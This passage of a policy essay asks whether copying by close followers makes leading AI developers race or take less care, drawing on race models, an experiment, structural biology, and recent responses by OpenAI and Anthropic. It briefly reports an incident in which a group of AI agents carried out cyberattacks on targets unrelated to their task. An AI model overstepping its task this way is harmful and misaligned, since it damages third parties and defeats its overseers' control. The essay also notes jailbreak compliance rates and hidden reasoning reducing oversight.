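That omission matters most for restraint. In Gan's example with three labs, one lab cuts its research to the level a common rule would set. The other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a firm that can credibly promise caution may lead its competitors to slow down. If new firms as capable as the old ones could enter freely, they would replace the lost research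 and the race would run as fast as before.

Holding back can even backfire with a single determined follower. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* describes two domestic rules that reduce the leading country's own chance of catastrophe but raise the world's. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage.

### How people behave in an artificial AI race

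*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about whether pressure from a rival makes people take risks. The experiment paired online participants as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned them 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

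The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The results supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60 (the difference was less than 0.03 standard deviations), and their general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. Unsafe choices were more common at a maximum of 10 per cent, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group later.

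The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. The odds of a player choosing unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, in a model that also accounts for the player's own last move and position. This is the firmest result in the study, and it fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors.

The finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of switching to unsafe development by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. By the same estimates, when both had just chosen unsafe development, each step behind lowered the odds of another unsafe choice by almost a fifth. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

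The design also limits what we can learn about entry from the experiment. Every player had one rival, and nobody could join, drop out strategically or copy. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment leaves out the shared losses that are central to most of the models.

### Rushed work in structural biology

Better evidence on entry comes from scientists competing to publish first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models researchers who decide whether to take up a project and how long to work on it before publishing. More time improves the work but raises the risk that someone else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that researchers will rush the projects where quality matters most.

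They tested this on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and similar molecules. The archive suits the test unusually well because it records objective measures of each structure's quality. As predicted, the structures with the most scientific potential drew more competition, and researchers completed them faster and to a lower standard.

Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which would also lower quality. Hill and Stein therefore looked at scientists whose jobs make them care less about publishing first. Among them, the links between a project's potential, its speed and its quality were weaker. Difficulty alone can't easily explain that difference, which suggests that the reward for publishing first caused at least part of the rush.

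Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive's founding in 1971. Other scientists could find and redo the poor work, but that might not be possible after a serious AI failure.

This is the only one of these studies in which the number of competitors depends on what they expect to gain, as it does under free entry. But its projects differ in the size of the prize, not in the cost of joining. It therefore supports the claim that a more valuable prize attracts more competitors and makes them rush, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a lower entry cost. If copying also shrinks the prize, the same reasoning implies that competitors would rush less. No one in the study commits to a budget before the others, so the findings apply to competitors in general rather than to leaders.

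*Research Races* (Llambias and Murphy, 2026) models two firms pursuing an innovation that takes two breakthroughs, where either firm can release the first without waiting for the second. When releasing is cheap, firms do so early to pre-empt each other. The release lets the rival catch up, and the second breakthrough may then be worth too little for anyone to pursue. Llambias and Murphy argue that cheap publishing has this effect in online news, leading to quick stories with less checking. In an extension, cheap publishing also attracts copiers, who reduce the profits of firms doing original reporting and push them further towards easy stories. In this account, copying makes careful work less worth finishing rather than making it faster.

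## How have leading AI developers responded to close followers and copying?

Leading AI developers have brought releases forward when a follower came close, but have also slowed down when followers were just as close. They have made some safety promises depend on what rivals do and have restricted access to some models. They usually explain these decisions by citing competition or danger in general, so copying is at most part of the reason.

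### Faster releases after DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the top free download in Apple's App Store, according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. Stock markets were in turmoil on 27 January because R1 seemed to show that better AI might not need ever more computing power, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*. That night Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that R1 was impressive for its price and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

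Altman was talking about release dates rather than research. He added that OpenAI would mostly carry on with its research plans, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. BGR guessed in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* that the release he meant was o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. If so, DeepSeek's R1 led OpenAI to sell an existing model sooner, which doesn't show that the company spent more on research.

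An earlier release can still mean less care, because it leaves less time to test the finished model. It also lets followers distill the model sooner, so a leader that releases early may shorten its own lead.

R1 almost certainly influenced Altman's promise, since he made it while responding to R1, but it is much less clear that copying did. He praised R1's price and welcomed a new competitor, and he would have had the same reason to hurry if DeepSeek had developed everything itself. He may also have wanted to reassure investors after a bad day for AI shares.

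In *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China published in May, Anthropic predicts that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will probably feel more pressure to release models quickly without prudent safety measures. It adds that governments may hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers have stayed close through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation.

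Together, these claims link copying to carelessness more directly than anything Altman said. But they are predictions about how companies will behave, not accounts of a company rushing a release. Anthropic also makes them while arguing for policies that would hold back some of its competitors.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most serious risks from its models, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

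In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach.

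The argument for this exception is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get a capability elsewhere, blocking it in one more model prevents less harm. The argument is weaker for accidents, because a model that might act against its developer's wishes is no safer when a rival's model is dangerous too.

Copying could make the exception easier to invoke. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so an open model distilled from a leader's model could be the kind of system OpenAI describes. But the exception doesn't depend on how a rival obtained the capability, so a rival that did all its own research could trigger it too.

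OpenAI also began to rely more on automated tests to speed up product development, though it said it had not abandoned human testing, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). This is evidence that OpenAI wanted to release products faster. It is only weak evidence that OpenAI accepted more risk, because automated tests can be quicker without being worse, and it does not connect the change to copying.

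Anthropic made a larger change when it replaced its policy on 24 February (Anthropic 2026). The earlier version required the company to pause if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards, and the new one drops that requirement. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Firstpost quotes a company statement blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

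The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July 2026 gives the reasoning in more detail: if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This resembles the free-entry argument, in which followers make up for any effort the leader withholds. But Anthropic also says that this situation had not yet arisen, so it changed its promise in anticipation of the problem rather than in response to a particular follower.

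*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that the new policy did not lower any existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, though GovAI's initial reaction was still rather negative. A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong objects that turning an unconditional promise into a conditional one is a massive change. The change also gives rivals a reason to doubt Anthropic's future promises, since the company has shown that it may rewrite them when competition increases.

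Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its competitors. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
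| All competitors with such models, or close to them, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation cheap copying is most likely to produce. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to. So its most demanding promise lasts only as long as its lead, much as the winner in the model by Armstrong and colleagues takes less care when its lead is smaller.

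Stopping Chinese companies from copying would not be enough for the first row to apply, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor, including OpenAI and Google, was close. Under the policy, copying could therefore lead Anthropic to take less care only if the follower that copies is the last close competitor left.

GovAI reports that, as part of the same change, Anthropic now treats a demanding standard for security against theft, from the think tank RAND, as a recommendation for the whole industry. Competition thus led the company to drop its own firm promise, which would have made copying harder.

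### Keeping models away from copiers

A developer can make distillation harder by hiding the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This reasoning is useful training material for a rival, which has less to learn from if it sees only the answer or a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also removes one way for outside researchers to check how the model reached its answer and whether it considered doing something harmful.

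Limiting who may use a model has a similar drawback. When only a few approved customers can use the model, a rival cannot easily train on its outputs, but independent testers who are not on the list cannot look for dangerous behavior either. If the developer keeps the model inside the company, outsiders may not know it exists.

Leading developers were discussing defenses against copying soon after DeepSeek released R1. ChinaTalk asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei about technical protection against distillation and espionage. By November 2026, Anthropic had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*.

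These measures respond to copying, but Anthropic's motive is not only commercial. In October 2024 it stopped requiring protection against distillation for its less capable models because they had not reached potentially harmful levels of capability, but it still treated distillation as a concern for more capable ones. A company worried only about lost sales would have had less reason to base this distinction on potential harm.

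The same problem arises with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026. The model could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. It was also useful for defense: with access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Restricting the model kept it away from rivals that might have distilled it, but the risk of attacks gave Anthropic good reason to restrict it even without any followers.

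Employees also want to withhold newer models because of the danger. Drawing on a colleague's reporting, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

A developer can keep information from rivals and still share it with others. Anthropic promises outside reviewers nearly complete versions of its risk reports and asks them to say publicly whether its redactions are justified, though they aren't allowed to reveal a model's design, cost or size. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared fully unredacted reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees. Fewer people therefore see the evidence, and the public must rely on their judgment.

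Hiding models might also make it harder for companies to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint may collapse if firms see each other's progress too late. A leader that withholds a model can still use it for research, so fewer public releases don't necessarily mean a slower race.

### Slowing down with followers close behind

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described an apparent lull in releases in August 2026, the month after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, though the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. If the lull was real, it suggests that close followers don't always make leaders hurry. But this was one commentator's impression, and companies may have been between releases. The White House was also planning to vet frontier models before their wide release.

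By then, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An international effort would include foreign followers, so the signatories were not asking American companies to hold back alone.

On 12 September, Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Copying is not among his reasons, though he does warn that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

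The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of a leader's proposal for restraint, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The endorsement committed them to little. Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen observe that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

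Anthropic then took some steps by itself. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, its chief executive described these steps and proposed legislation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company had put off training its next model until at least January. Parekh lists several other measures:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.
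- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.
- It has moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others.

The training delay is the best evidence that concern about copying can slow a leader down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights. A leader that expects somebody to try to steal its next model has a reason to wait until it can protect the model.

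In the same passage, Amodei puts the usual gap between American developers at a few months at most, and says that Chinese models seldom trail by more than 6–12 months. A six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead. It therefore helps Anthropic's American rivals much more than its Chinese followers. If fear of being overtaken governed Anthropic's decisions, the American rivals should have been the first to deter it from delaying.

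Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that postponing the training run while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. By the same model, the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress. These forecasts by the AI Futures Project are uncertain, but they show why a postponed training run is a poor measure of research effort. Moving senior researchers to safety work may reduce that effort more.

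Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before companies use a much stronger model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His estimate generously assumes that companies apply the wait to every improvement from January 2027. He supports the idea but thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries probably need an agreement.

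### What the proposals assume about followers

Amodei wants Anthropic to show that careful practices are possible, so that rivals adopt them to attract staff and customers. He distinguishes this from a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he considers inadequate.

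But Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His motive resembles that of the careful leader among careless followers. In its May paper, Anthropic supports this view with evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of the previous year. The US government's testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

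These figures are reason to worry about misuse, especially because people can freely modify open-weight models. But they don't show which country's developers are more likely to lose control of an advanced model, and the incident that alarmed Amodei in September involved an American company.

Amodei also wants to slow Chinese followers. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and argues that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. If that is right, slowing followers gives leaders more time to be careful, though they may not use it that way.

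OpenAI puts more emphasis on the benefits of competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Under shared limits, a careful company would not have to hold back alone, whether or not its closest rival had copied it.

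David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but the developers of many small custom models cannot.

The race models support part of this criticism. A fixed cost of complying with regulation acts like a higher entry cost. In the running example, raising every firm's entry cost from 0.5 to 1 halves the pace of the race and multiplies the leader's expected profit by eight, even though the leader pays the higher cost too. A rule can therefore both slow a dangerous race and benefit the company that proposed it.

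Other parts of the plan fit the criticism less well. A waiting period hurts a company most if its new model would greatly speed up its own research, and that company is probably a leader. Parekh also describes the rules as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most makers of small models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models that people can download and customize, so the rules might not cover many of the copies that make followers dangerous.

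Commercial motives could also explain the timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slower pace. A leader loses less from a slowdown if everyone else has to slow down too. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of its November measures. The rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

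### Separating copying from other pressures

Several things besides copying might have changed leaders' behavior in this period. The leading American companies were only a few months apart, which would have put pressure on them even if nobody could copy their work. Rivalry with China would also continue if Chinese developers relied entirely on their own research. Investors worried about the cost of AI in January 2025, while in late 2026 they could buy shares in a leading developer. The effect of AI-assisted research is especially hard to isolate, because Amodei dates the acceleration to roughly the summer when Kimi K3 appeared.

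Comparing the leaders' conduct before and after R1 or Kimi K3 would therefore mix the effect of copying with the effects of everything else. A better comparison would be between leaders' responses to two followers with similar models, prices and release terms, one of which had relied heavily on distillation while the other had done its own research. If leaders reacted the same way to both, they would be responding to competition. A stronger reaction to the follower that relied on distillation would suggest that they also cared about how easily others could repeat its success.

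Researchers could also compare AI developers before and after Moonshot's reported switch from distilling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to distilling Google's and Meta's. They could measure changes in each company's research spending, time from finished training to release, and hours of outside testing. If being copied makes a leader hurry, Google and Meta should have sped up or cut testing relative to the other two. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because Moonshot's finished model competes with all four companies regardless of whose outputs it used. OpenAI and Anthropic also chose to block Moonshot, perhaps as part of wider changes in their plans that also affected their spending, release times or testing.

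The November chip rule is less useful for this purpose because it raises the cost of entry but does not stop followers from copying. It also took effect only eleven days before Amodei published his second essay, and Anthropic had already postponed its training run.

Any of these comparisons would need internal figures on research spending and testing time. Amodei has proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could record the figures the same way at each company and publish only the changes, which would reveal little to rivals.
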